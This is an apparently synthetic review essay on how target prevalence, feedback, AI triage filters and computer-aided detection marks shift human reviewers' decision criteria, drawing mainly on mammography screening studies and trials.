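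Lyu and colleagues suggest that people monitor whatever they can. Someone without feedback knows roughly how often she has said "yes". If she notices herself saying it less often, she may suspect that she is missing targets and start saying it more often. Someone with feedback can count her errors. When targets are rare, most of her errors are false alarms, so she says "yes" less often.

Two studies from 2026 extended this to visual search. In Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, people looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 80% of displays in some blocks and 20% in others. The 106 participants who received feedback missed more targets and gave up sooner when targets were rare. Another 98 who received no feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search time, but raised more false alarms when targets were rare. In the meta-analysis by Caruso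 and colleagues, the shift in criterion was about one standard deviation larger in studies with feedback after every trial than in studies with none. They conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the prevalence effect in many real jobs, where people seldom learn the result immediately.

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) found that both experts and novices adjusted their criterion for identifying immature blood cells, a sign of leukaemia, only when they received feedback.

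But feedback isn't always necessary. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed two experiments in which students classified the same kind of cell. The students received no feedback after the practice rounds, but before each block they learned what share of the cells were blasts. They still missed more blasts when blasts were rare, and missed 51% of them at a base rate of 10%. Knowing the base rate seems to have had the same effect as feedback in other studies. The simplest explanation that fits all these results is that people move their criterion towards the ideal when they have a reliable idea of the base rate, and rely on their own pattern of answers when they don't.

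On that account, a filter would make reviewers more willing to call items bad if they know, or can learn, that bad items are common in their queue. Without that information, they may keep their old criterion or become stricter. The radio astronomers who used V-FASTR hardly noticed how much their queue had changed. In a large online study of skin images, *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) found that a block of rare targets with feedback left people stricter in the next block. A reviewer who has spent months on an unfiltered stream may also keep using the same criterion when she moves to the filtered queue.

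### Bursts and planted items

Many attempts to make people better at finding rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including forced delays before answering and eye trackers that showed people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. One method that worked in the 2007 baggage experiments was to insert a short burst of trials in the middle of the task. Half the bags in the burst held a weapon, and people learned after each trial whether they had been right. They carried the more lenient criterion from these trials into the ordinary ones that followed.

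Becker and colleagues compared a burst of 50 such trials, half of which contained a target, to 50 trials scattered through the task, all of which contained one. Their 102 participants searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a target, and received feedback only on the 50 extra trials. Both methods raised the catch rate, with no reliable difference between them, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, planting raised the catch rate from 68.0% to 75.6%.

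Airports already use Threat Image Projection systems, which insert a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and tell the screener it was planted as soon as she detects it. The systems are used mainly to train screeners and check their performance, and a screener whose monthly score falls too low has to retrain. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that planted threats may also help screeners find real ones.

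This benefit was limited to the kind of target planted. In one of their experiments, people searched for both Ts and Os, but some were given planted targets of only one kind. Their catch rate rose for that kind but not for the other. Eye tracking in the later experiment showed that this happened because people looked first at shapes that resembled the targets planted most often. They inspected about as many items as before and were no more likely to recognise a target once they had looked at it. An organisation that plants only familiar kinds of bad item therefore can't expect reviewers to get better at finding unfamiliar ones.

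People respond to how common each kind of target is, not only to the overall base rate. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. A filter may therefore raise the overall base rate to 10% and still leave one type of harmful action so rare that reviewers overlook it.

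Planted items can also increase false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) tested them in simulated breast screening. Participants found more tumours, but their false alarm rate almost tripled, to 20%, and they were no better at telling tumours from normal tissue. In Becker's task, people could easily tell an L from a T once they looked at it, so they could say "yes" more often without making many mistakes. In mammograms, harmless tissue often resembles a tumour. Agent actions are probably more like mammograms, because many legitimate commands look harmful out of context.

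In a simulated mammogram task, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota gave participants false feedback that exaggerated how many cancers they had missed. The participants became so ready to report cancer that the usual effect reversed. A workplace probably couldn't use this method for long, because it depends on misleading the reviewers.

### A field experiment on labelling

Epping and colleagues also tested honest feedback on a commercial platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Their 290 participants classified blood cells, of which 20% were blasts. One image in three came from a separate set with known answers, and participants received feedback only on these. Blasts made up 20% of the feedback images for half the participants, as in the unlabelled stream, and 50% for the other half.

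When blasts made up 20% of the feedback examples, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts in the unlabelled stream and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. When blasts made up 50%, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together, although the stream itself had not changed. People had estimated its base rate from the feedback examples, so whoever chooses those examples also influences the reviewers' threshold.

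Adding reviewers is a poor substitute, because they tend to share the same bias. If each of three reviewers independently catches 40% of bad items, a majority vote catches only 35%. In the student experiments, individuals missed just over half the blasts at a base rate of 10%, and larger groups missed more than smaller ones.

Epping and colleagues got better results by correcting people's judgements afterwards. Some participants gave a probability that each cell was a blast instead of a yes or no. The researchers then adjusted the probabilities with this formula:

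ln(corrected odds) = α × ln(stated odds) + β

α spreads the estimates out or draws them together, and β moves them all up or down. The researchers fit both values to the images with known answers. They corrected each person's estimates, averaged the estimates from nine people, and then corrected the average. When 20% of the feedback images were blasts, this average missed about 9% of blasts and wrongly flagged about 3% of other cells, while the share of "blast" votes from nine people who answered yes or no missed 28% of blasts. Correcting only the individual estimates raised each person's miss rate to nearly 60%, and averaging those estimates without the second correction still missed about 55%.

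This method adjusts the criterion in software but does not change the reviewers' habits. It requires several people to judge each item and enough items with known answers to fit the formula. If the items with known answers differ from those in the queue, the correction may be wrong.

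## What happens when radiologists read a list enriched with cancers

Evidence on how radiologists read enriched lists comes from reader studies and working screening programmes. In a reader study, researchers select old mammograms with known outcomes and can choose a set in which half are cancers. In a screening programme, software sorts new mammograms by risk before radiologists open them, which raises the share of cancers much less. Reader studies show larger changes in behaviour, but they also differ from real screening in ways other than the share of cancers.

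### The same mammograms in two settings

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 screening mammograms taken at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden between 2010 and 2013. Half came from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years, and half from randomly chosen women who stayed healthy. Hospital records showed what radiologists had decided about each exam during ordinary screening.

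Three other radiologists then read all 758 exams as one list, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it. Nobody told them what share of the women had cancer. As in the original screening, two radiologists read each exam, and if either flagged it, a pair of radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman.

| | Original screening | Enriched list, no AI | Enriched list, with AI | AI alone |
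|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (sensitivity) | 61% | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 33% | 14% | 4% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% | 96% |
| d′ | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Criterion | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The criterion in this table is the distance of the cutoff for recall from the midpoint between the two curves of signal detection theory, calculated as −[z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)] ÷ 2. Positive values mean that readers leaned towards clearing exams, and negative values towards recalling women. The last column counts every exam that the software scored above its preset threshold, with no radiologist involved.

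The criterion moved in the direction that the prevalence effect predicts. When half the cases on a list are cancers, an ideal reader has a criterion of zero if they weigh both errors equally, and a negative criterion if they consider misses worse. But d′ also fell, from 2.4 to 1.3. The readers caught 81% of cancers with a false alarm rate of 33%. If only the criterion had moved, the false alarm rate at that catch rate would have been about 6%.

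### Why discriminability seemed to fall

Part of the gap may exist because different radiologists did the original readings. The study radiologists also had less information, because they could not see earlier mammograms or a woman's medical history. An earlier image can show that a suspicious shape has been there unchanged for years. Without it, more healthy women appear to need further tests.

A false alarm in the study also had no consequences for a patient, which may have made the readers more willing to recall patients. But Evans and colleagues' laboratory list was also half cancers, and false alarms rose only slightly while d′ went up. So reading an enriched list in a laboratory doesn't always produce a jump like the one at Karolinska.

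The mammograms were not unusually difficult, because the AI, which also had no earlier images, caught 69% of the cancers with false alarms on only 4% of the healthy women. The spectrum effect cannot explain the fall in d′ either, because the healthy women were a random sample. In a real filtered queue, that effect could lower the measured d′ further.

Nearly half of the fall in d′ arose in the consensus discussions. For the flags alone, before any discussion, d′ fell from 2.0 to 1.4. In the original screening, readers flagged 17 healthy women, and 11 of them were cleared in discussion. On the enriched list without AI, readers flagged 126 healthy women, and only two were cleared in discussion, along with 11 women who had cancer. The people in these discussions had been reading the same enriched list, so they probably shared the expectation that cancer was likely.

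The formula for d′ may also exaggerate the loss. It assumes that the curve for cancers is as wide as the curve for harmless cases. Cancers range from obvious masses to barely visible distortions, so their curve is probably wider. If it is, the calculated d′ falls when readers lower their criterion, even if their skill stays the same. A criterion shift alone would fit the results if the curve for cancers were about 2.9 times as wide as the curve for harmless cases. That ratio seems too large, but a smaller one could account for some of the fall. The values also describe the combined decisions of two readers and a discussion, so they summarize the results rather than measure any one person's threshold.

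Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the readers gradually realised how common cancer was and unconsciously lowered their threshold. This is plausible, especially as two of the three readers co-wrote the paper and may have had some idea of its design. A comparison of early and late exams in the first session would have tested this explanation, but the paper doesn't include one.

### How the AI results changed the readings

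The AI system, Lunit's Insight MMG, gave each exam a score from 0 to 100 and marked suspicious places. Its threshold was chosen in an earlier study to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. The software therefore applied a normal screening threshold to a list that was half cancers.

Readers who saw the AI's results changed 168 of their earlier decisions from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. Of the 168, 161 concerned exams that they had rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, so the AI mostly affected borderline cases. The new decision was right in 111 of the 168 changes, but in the other 57 the reader cleared a woman who had cancer. After the discussions, the team missed 39 cancers that it had found without AI and found 16 that it had missed.

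The session with AI always came second, so some of the change may reflect practice or familiarity with the images. The same may be true of the drop in average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds per exam. Even with the AI's help, the radiologists' d′ was 1.8, compared with 2.2 for the software alone, because they kept many of their own false alarms.

Whether the AI improved the readings depends on the base rate and on how much each type of error matters. On this list, the readers missed 23 more cancers with AI and raised 71 fewer false alarms, or about three fewer for each extra miss. If the same error rates applied to a list with 2% cancers, the readers would avoid about 150 false alarms for each extra miss. In practice, the error rates would probably change with the base rate.

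### A filtered queue in Córdoba

The trial in Córdoba, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, shows how much a working filter can enrich a reading list. Its software, Transpara, gave each of 31,301 exams a score from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, only the 11,384 exams scoring 8 to 10 went to radiologists. Two radiologists also read all the exams without AI, so the researchers could compare both strategies on the same women.

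The strategies together found 252 cancers, or 0.8% of the full stream. The queue contained 241 of them, a base rate of 2.1%. The filter multiplied the odds of cancer by about 2.7, whereas going from 0.8% to the Karolinska list's 50% would multiply them by more than 120. Because the ideal criterion depends on the logarithm of the odds, the ideal shift for the Córdoba filter is only about a fifth as large at the same d′. The Karolinska results therefore probably overstate the effect of this kind of triage on readers.

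OncoDaily reports these totals:

| | Standard reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| False alarm rate | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Precision of recalls | 13.19% | 13.23% |

Detection and recall each rose by about 15%, and precision hardly changed. The trial's limit for the relative increase in recalls was 5%, so the AI strategy failed that test with a rise of 14.8%, although Allegretto describes the recall rate as having passed.

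Of the 241 cancers in the queue, standard reading found 187 (78%), and radiologists reading the queue with AI support found 228 (95%). The gain is large, although both percentages are too high because the total excludes cancers that both strategies missed. Nobody yet knows how many of those there were.

False alarm rates are harder to compare because the filter had removed most of the exams that were easy to clear. Under the AI strategy, radiologists recalled about 1,500 healthy women, or 13% of those in the queue. The standard readers recalled about 1,300, or 4.2% of all the healthy women. On the queue's exams alone, their false alarm rate could have been as high as 12%.

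The net rise of about 190 false alarms understates the increase among exams in the queue. Nobody read the low-risk exams under the AI strategy, so any false alarms that the standard readers raised on those exams disappeared, offsetting part of the increase. If the standard readers had recalled 1% of the healthy women in the low-risk group, false alarms on the queue's exams would have risen by about 390, or 35%. The true figure depends on how the standard readers' recalls were split between the two groups, which the totals don't show.

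A lower criterion probably explains only some of the 41 extra cancers found in the queue. If the standard readers recalled 1% of the healthy low-risk women, their d′ on the queue's exams was about 2.0, and lowering their criterion enough to produce the observed false alarms would have found about 12 more cancers. If they recalled 3%, the same calculation gives about 25. The remaining cancers suggest that radiologists also became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, either because the AI marks helped them or because they read the smaller queue more attentively.

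### Enrichment or marks?

The radiologists who read the Córdoba queue had both an enriched list and AI marks, and the trial had no group with only one of them. An earlier study at the same unit partly isolates the effect of the marks. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) examined a year in which radiologists had AI marks from the same software but still read every exam. It compared 11,998 women from that year with a matched group of the same size from the year before.

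With marks and no filter, the recall rate rose from 5.4% to 6.1%, the same increase of 0.7 percentage points as in the later trial. Marks alone could therefore account for the whole increase in recalls in the trial. Cancers found rose from 5.8 to 9.0 per 1,000 women, and precision rose from 10.6% to 14.6%. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and the earlier year began in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic could have changed which women came for screening or how long they had waited, so AI may not have caused all of these increases.

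Comparing types of image doesn't settle whether enrichment or marks raised recalls. Some women in the trial had ordinary digital mammograms, and others had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of thin slices. The filter removed similar shares of both (62% of mammograms and 66% of tomosynthesis exams), but recalls rose by 1.3 percentage points for mammograms and stayed about the same for tomosynthesis. If enrichment always raised recalls, they should have risen for both. Marks don't explain the difference either, because the radiologists had them for both types. In the marks-only study, recalls instead rose from 4.9% to 5.7% for tomosynthesis, while the smaller rise for mammograms could have been chance.

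Marks can also raise a radiologist's expectation of cancer, as enrichment does. In the marks-only study, the software placed each exam in a low, intermediate or elevated risk category, and 21.3% of exams in the elevated category turned out to be cancer. A radiologist who sees that label has good reason to expect cancer even if her list isn't enriched. To separate the two influences, a trial would need some radiologists to read the filtered queue without marks and others to read the full stream with them.

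### Why recalls fell in Denmark

*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, compared 60,751 women screened before the Capital Region of Denmark's screening programme introduced AI with 58,246 screened after. The recall rate fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, a relative drop of 20.5%, while the share of women with a detected cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%. The false-positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and precision rose from 22.6% to 33.6%.

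The software doesn't easily explain why results in Denmark and Córdoba moved in opposite directions. Denmark used Transpara 1.7.1, according to AuntMinnie, and Córdoba used Transpara 1.7. The Danish programme first treated exams scoring 5 or below as likely normal, then raised the limit to 7 in May 2022, matching Córdoba's.

The main difference in Denmark was that one senior radiologist read each low-risk exam, instead of two radiologists. These exams made up about 70% of the total, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. With one reader instead of two, there are fewer chances for a false alarm. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a study of the same change by Balta and colleagues, in which single reading of exams scoring 1 to 7 reduced recalls by 11.8% without losing any cancers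 found at screening. A similar effect could explain over half of the Danish fall in recalls.

The single readers may also have needed stronger evidence before calling an exam suspicious, as the prevalence effect predicts for exams the software rated as likely normal. Their seniority may have reduced false alarms too.

But fewer false alarms on low-risk exams can't fully explain the contrast with Córdoba, where nobody read those exams and all such false alarms disappeared. Recalls there still rose because the increase among the exams radiologists did read was larger than the number avoided. The two programmes also settle disagreements differently. In Córdoba's regular programme, a woman is recalled if either reader wants it, so one radiologist convinced by a mark is enough. In Denmark, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish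 capital*, radiologists who disagree discuss the case or bring in a third colleague.

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, compared recall rates across six programmes and trials and found both rises and falls. They suggest that the direction depends on the triage threshold and on how radiologists settle disagreements. Denmark and Córdoba used similar thresholds, so the rule for settling disagreements is the more likely explanation for the difference between them. But Denmark presumably also held discussions before AI, so the discussions may have prevented a rise in the recall rate without causing the fall. And at Karolinska, discussions cleared almost none of the healthy women flagged on the enriched list.

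Other changes in Denmark complicate the comparison. The median time since a woman's last screening rose from 845 to 993 days, which gave cancers longer to grow and probably accounts for some of the extra detections and the higher precision. The longer gap doesn't readily explain why there were fewer recalls. According to AuntMinnie, Lauritzen's team still planned to measure the separate effects of sorting exams by risk, AI support and radiologists' access to earlier images. Ciurescu and colleagues also warn that improvements in before-and-after studies may come from other changes over time.

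### Programme totals can hide two opposite shifts

A later Danish study of 270,974 women by Lauritzen and colleagues had longer follow-up, so its results include cancers diagnosed between screenings. Sensitivity rose from 69.7% before AI was introduced to 73.3% afterward, and specificity rose from 97.9% to 98.3%. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.5 before AI and 2.7 after it, with the criterion at about 0.75 in both periods.

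MASAI, the large Swedish trial introduced earlier, is stronger evidence because it randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard reading. The ASCO Post reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. d′ was therefore about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without. Neither programme's totals show the surge in false alarms seen among the Karolinska readers.

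But these totals combine high-risk and low-risk exams, so they could hide opposite changes in the two groups. Suppose, with invented figures, that a programme screens 100,000 healthy women, and the software rates 70,000 as low-risk and 30,000 as high-risk. Before AI, radiologists wrongly recall 1% of the low-risk women and 5% of the high-risk women, or 2,200 in total. After AI, they recall 0.3% of the low-risk women and 6% of the high-risk women, or 2,010. The total falls even though radiologists have become more willing to recall high-risk women.

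Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect more false alarms and fewer misses on high-risk lists, and the reverse on low-risk lists. They cite an earlier reader study in which radiologists reading a high-prevalence list seemed to shift this way. A working programme could test this by using its current software to score mammograms from before AI was introduced, then comparing recall rates before and after its introduction among exams with the same score. It would also have to account for changes in the number of readers and in the use of marks.

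## How reliance on computer marks changes the search

A computer mark shows a radiologist where to look, but it can also lead her to look less carefully everywhere else. Psychologists call this complacency, meaning that a person checks less because she assumes an automated aid has already checked. A complacent reviewer never sees some of the evidence, so complacency is different from a criterion shift, which changes how a reviewer weighs the evidence she has seen.

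### Looking less while demanding less

Suppose software flags a mammogram and marks a harmless cyst in the left breast but does not mark a small cancer in the right. The radiologist knows cancer is common on her list, so she would probably recall the woman if she examined the right breast closely. But the mark draws her attention to the cyst, she decides it is harmless, and she clears the exam.

The two effects can work against each other, as in this example with invented numbers. Without software, she examines the right-hand spot in 90% of such cases and recalls the woman in 70% of those, so she catches 63% of these cancers. On an enriched list with marks, she examines the spot in only 60% of cases. Her criterion is more lenient, so she recalls 85% of the women whose right-hand spot she examines, but she still catches only 51% of the cancers. She may also raise more false alarms, because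 she is readier to recall women for the spots that the software marks as well.

A reader can reasonably pay somewhat less attention to an unmarked image, because the missing mark is evidence against cancer. If software marks 80% of images with cancer and 24% of healthy ones, the absence of a mark divides the odds of cancer by 3.8. At a d′ of 2, an ideal reader would raise her criterion for that image by about 0.7 standard deviations. A reader makes a mistake if she treats the missing mark as proof that there is no cancer or overestimates how many cancers the software marks.

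In 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe used eye tracking to measure how computer marks changed the way people searched for a letter T among Ls. In their first experiment, people missed unmarked targets more often when they had marks than when they had none. In the second, the difference was not statistically significant. In both experiments, people examined less of the image when they had marks, so miss rates alone would have shown no sign of complacency in the second.

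### Rare cancers with correct, wrong and missing marks

In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), Kunar, Watson and colleagues tested computer marks in a search for rare targets. They pasted pictures of a cancerous mass onto normal mammograms and trained 24 volunteers to find it. Each volunteer viewed 5,000 images over five sessions, and 100 of the images (2%) contained a cancer. Of these, 60 had a red box around the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. About a quarter of the healthy images also had a box. The volunteers knew that the box would usually contain the cancer if there was one, but could be wrong or missing.

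| | Cancers missed when 2% of images had one | Cancers missed when 50% had one |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Box in the wrong place | 14.8% | 2.5% |
| No box on this image | 25.8% | 1.7% |
| Separate group that never saw boxes | 10.2% | 0.7% |

A cancer without a box was little more likely to be missed when cancers were common, but when they were rare, volunteers missed a quarter of the cancers without a box. That was two and a half times the miss rate of the group that never saw boxes. Across all 100 cancers shown when cancers were rare, volunteers with boxes missed 11.5%, about the same as those without. The boxes helped volunteers find the cancers that were marked, but extra misses among the unmarked ones cancelled out the gain.

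A box in the wrong place did less harm than no box, perhaps because a box anywhere meant the image was more likely to contain a cancer. Of the 1,250 images with a box, 80 had a cancer (6.4%), compared with 20 of the 3,750 images without a box (0.5%). Volunteers who noticed this had good reason to search longer when they saw a box. The group that saw boxes took 0.75 seconds to clear a healthy image with a box and 0.67 seconds to clear one without, while the group that never saw boxes took 0.93 seconds.

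The shorter times suggest that volunteers with boxes searched less, although they also had five times as many images to practise on. Some of the extra misses were probably due to the prevalence effect, since cancer was about a quarter as common in images without a box as in the whole set. The experiment can't separate this effect from complacency because it did not track the volunteers' eyes.

In later experiments in the same series, people looked for several kinds of mass, some cancerous and some benign. When masses were rare and there were no boxes, people missed 20.0% of cancers and raised false alarms on 13.1% of healthy images. Another group, who had boxes, missed 3.0% of the cancers inside a box, 24.4% of those outside one and 16.3% of those in images with no box.

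When an image had no box, the group with boxes was worse at telling masses from healthy tissue than the group without boxes. They reported masses so readily that they still caught more cancers, so a missing box appears harmless if only the miss rates are considered. But they also raised false alarms on 32.2% of the healthy images that had no box. The average rates give them a d′ of about 1.4 on images with no box, compared with about 2.0 for the group without boxes. When the box was in the wrong place, their d′ was only 0.8.

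The missing boxes may not have caused all of this. In a final experiment with common masses, another group with boxes raised false alarms on only 6.9% of healthy images that had no box. Their d′ on images without a box was about 2.5, close to the 2.6 of people who had searched for common masses without any boxes. In that experiment, only a misplaced box clearly hurt performance, lowering d′ to about 2.1. The boxes influenced how people judged a mass as well as whether they found it. Kunar and colleagues found that people were more likely to misidentify a mass they had noticed if it lay outside the box.

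### Older detection software in clinics

Radiologists had used such marks for years before current AI systems appeared. Older systems could mark about 90% of breast cancers, but they also placed about one false mark on every two images. A screening exam usually has four images, so a radiologist reading 1,000 exams would see about 2,000 false marks. If five of those exams had cancer, she would also see correct marks on four or five cancers. She would have to dismiss more than 400 false marks for every cancer correctly marked.

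American clinics adopted the software widely, at an estimated cost of more than $400 million a year by 2015, but the clinical results were disappointing. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites a 2007 study by Fenton and colleagues as evidence that false marks led to more recalls of healthy women. It also describes a large 2015 comparison across screening centres by Lehman and colleagues, which found no improvement in sensitivity, specificity or cancer detection when radiologists used the software. The results of a British trial, CADET II, were more encouraging. It found in 2008 that one reader with the software detected about as many cancers as two readers without it.

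These comparisons don't show whether complacency cancelled out the benefit of correct marks or whether radiologists ignored most of the marks. In a smaller 2004 study by Zheng and colleagues, eight radiologists found fewer abnormalities in areas that the software had not marked, which suggests complacency. Cancers were common in that study, so it couldn't show whether the problem is worse at the low prevalence found in screening, as it was for Kunar's volunteers.

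### Experienced readers and cancers that AI misses

Current software marks cancers more accurately, which gives readers more reason to trust it. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the software is wrong. *Radiology* published the full study in July 2026. Automation bias, a broader term than complacency, is any tendency to follow a machine's opinion too readily.

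Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with AI marks from Lunit's software. The researchers had chosen the set to contain many AI errors. The software had correctly marked 26 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy women's exams.

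Where the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader would have missed about four or five more of the 14 cancers with AI. Where the AI wrongly marked a healthy woman's exam, the readers' specificity improved from 21% without AI to 39% with it.

The low starting figure of 21% means that, without AI, readers wrongly flagged about four in five of the healthy exams that the software also wrongly flagged. But they could find most of the cancers that the software missed, and no longer did so once they saw its marks.

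It is less obvious why readers with AI also dismissed more of the false marks. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area on a normal mammogram when they read it without AI. With AI, they saw three marks on it, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and only two did. A low score may have reassured them about an area they would otherwise have worried about.

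The readers may also have become stricter in general. Their false alarm rate on the wrongly marked healthy exams fell from 79% to 61%, equivalent to raising their criterion by about half a standard deviation. The same shift on the cancers that the AI missed would have lowered sensitivity from 71% to about 51%, but it actually fell to 39%. A stricter criterion could therefore explain more than half of the fall, though this estimate treats medians from small, very different sets of cases as if they described a single reader.

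Complacency could explain the rest. On cancers that the AI missed, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with AI, down from 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort. But the drop is only 6%, and fixating on fewer points per second doesn't necessarily mean covering less of the image. If the absence of marks made readers search less, the same drop should appear in healthy exams without marks, but there were only six such exams, too few to test this.

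The readings with AI always came second, so the order could have affected the results. But practice or memory of the images should normally help readers find the 14 cancers, and they found fewer with AI. The readers also had little experience working with AI. More experience could make them better at recognising its mistakes, or more inclined to trust it.

Wrong advice can mislead even experienced radiologists. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists categorised mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Inside Precision Medicine reports that among those who averaged more than 15 years' experience, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5% when the advice was wrong. The advice concerned the category, not where to look, so it probably influenced their judgement more than their search.

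Another eye-tracking study found no such harm overall. In Hall (2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI support from Transpara, the software used in Córdoba. Sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change, and the area under the curve rose by 4%. With AI, radiologists looked longer at areas containing lesions, which RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* presents as a benefit. Since total reading time stayed the same, they must have spent less time on the rest of the image. This helps when the software has marked the right area but can hurt otherwise.

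The two studies are compatible because the British test set contained far more AI errors than an ordinary workload would. If software marks 90% of cancers and readers' sensitivity on the other 10% falls by 32 points, their overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 points. A 3.6-point rise in their sensitivity on the marked cancers would offset that loss. A screening programme can therefore find more cancers overall with AI marks while its radiologists become much worse at finding those the software misses.

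### When readers discount a flag

Readers can also trust software too little. The clearest evidence comes from the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which screened 54,991 women in Stockholm in 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists and Lunit's software each assessed every exam independently. If any of the three flagged an exam, it went to a consensus discussion on whether to recall the woman. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, compares those decisions by who or what had raised the flag.

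| Source of the flag | Exams discussed | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| AI and both radiologists | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

In each of the first two rows, two of the three assessments were negative. Yet the panel recalled women three times as often when the one flag came from a radiologist as when it came from the AI, and the women recalled on a radiologist's flag were much less likely to have cancer.

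A panel that recalls only the most suspicious-looking 4.6% of exams will have higher precision than one that recalls 14.2%, even if the two sets of flags are equally good. The difference in precision therefore doesn't prove that the panel was too hard on the AI's flags. The number of cancers found per exam discussed is a better comparison. The panel found 19 cancers among 1,886 AI-only flags (1.0%) and nine among 1,858 single-radiologist flags (0.5%), although it recalled far fewer women from the AI-only group. Any cancers among the 1,800 AI-only exams that the panel cleared would add to the 19.

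Only follow-up can show how many cancers those 1,800 exams contained. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that Dembrower's team planned to count cancers that appeared between screenings. The team also cautions that mistrust may not explain the low recall rate, since the AI may flag exams whose signs of cancer are less obvious to radiologists. Both radiologists had already read each exam without flagging it, so the panel had some reason to doubt the AI's flags.

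The AI's advantage also held for invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 13% of women recalled on an AI-only flag had invasive cancer, compared with about 3% of those recalled on a single radiologist's flag.

The panel also gave little weight to the AI's failure to flag an exam. When both radiologists flagged an exam that the AI had not, the panel recalled 57% of the women, and 351 of the 360 turned out not to have cancer. More reliance on the AI would have spared many of them further tests, but the panel could have missed up to nine cancers.

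Taib's readers seem to have relied too much on the absence of a mark, and the Stockholm panel too little. One difference is that Taib's readers saw the marks while they were still searching, so a missing mark could stop a concern from arising. The Stockholm radiologists had formed their own opinions before the discussion, so the panel had to decide whether to drop a concern that a colleague had already raised. But marks can also lead readers to drop existing concerns. In the Karolinska study, radiologists reversed some of their own correct decisions after seeing the AI's results.

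### Remedies that researchers have tested

If marks do harm because they arrive too early, readers could search first and see the marks afterwards. American regulators require this order for conventional detection software. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) objected in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* that people may search less carefully the first time if they know the software will check after them. In their experiment, non-experts covered less of the image on a first look when marks were to follow.

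Even so, answering before seeing the marks seems to help. In a later experiment at Kunar's university, 20 volunteers searched mammograms, 10% of which had a cancer. In one session they saw the marks immediately, and in another they gave an answer first, then saw the marks and answered again. Answering first reduced misses overall, mainly when the mark was in the wrong place. It slightly increased misses of correctly marked cancers and made no reliable difference for cancers the software had left unmarked. This may be because a second look at an image with no marks gives people nothing new to consider.

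Showing marks only on request was less successful. In a companion experiment, volunteers asked for them on only 34% of images, and were no more likely to ask when an image contained a cancer. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. An earlier letter-search study by Drew, Guthrie and Reback suggested that marks on request reduce the harm from software errors, but it did not compare them with automatic marks.

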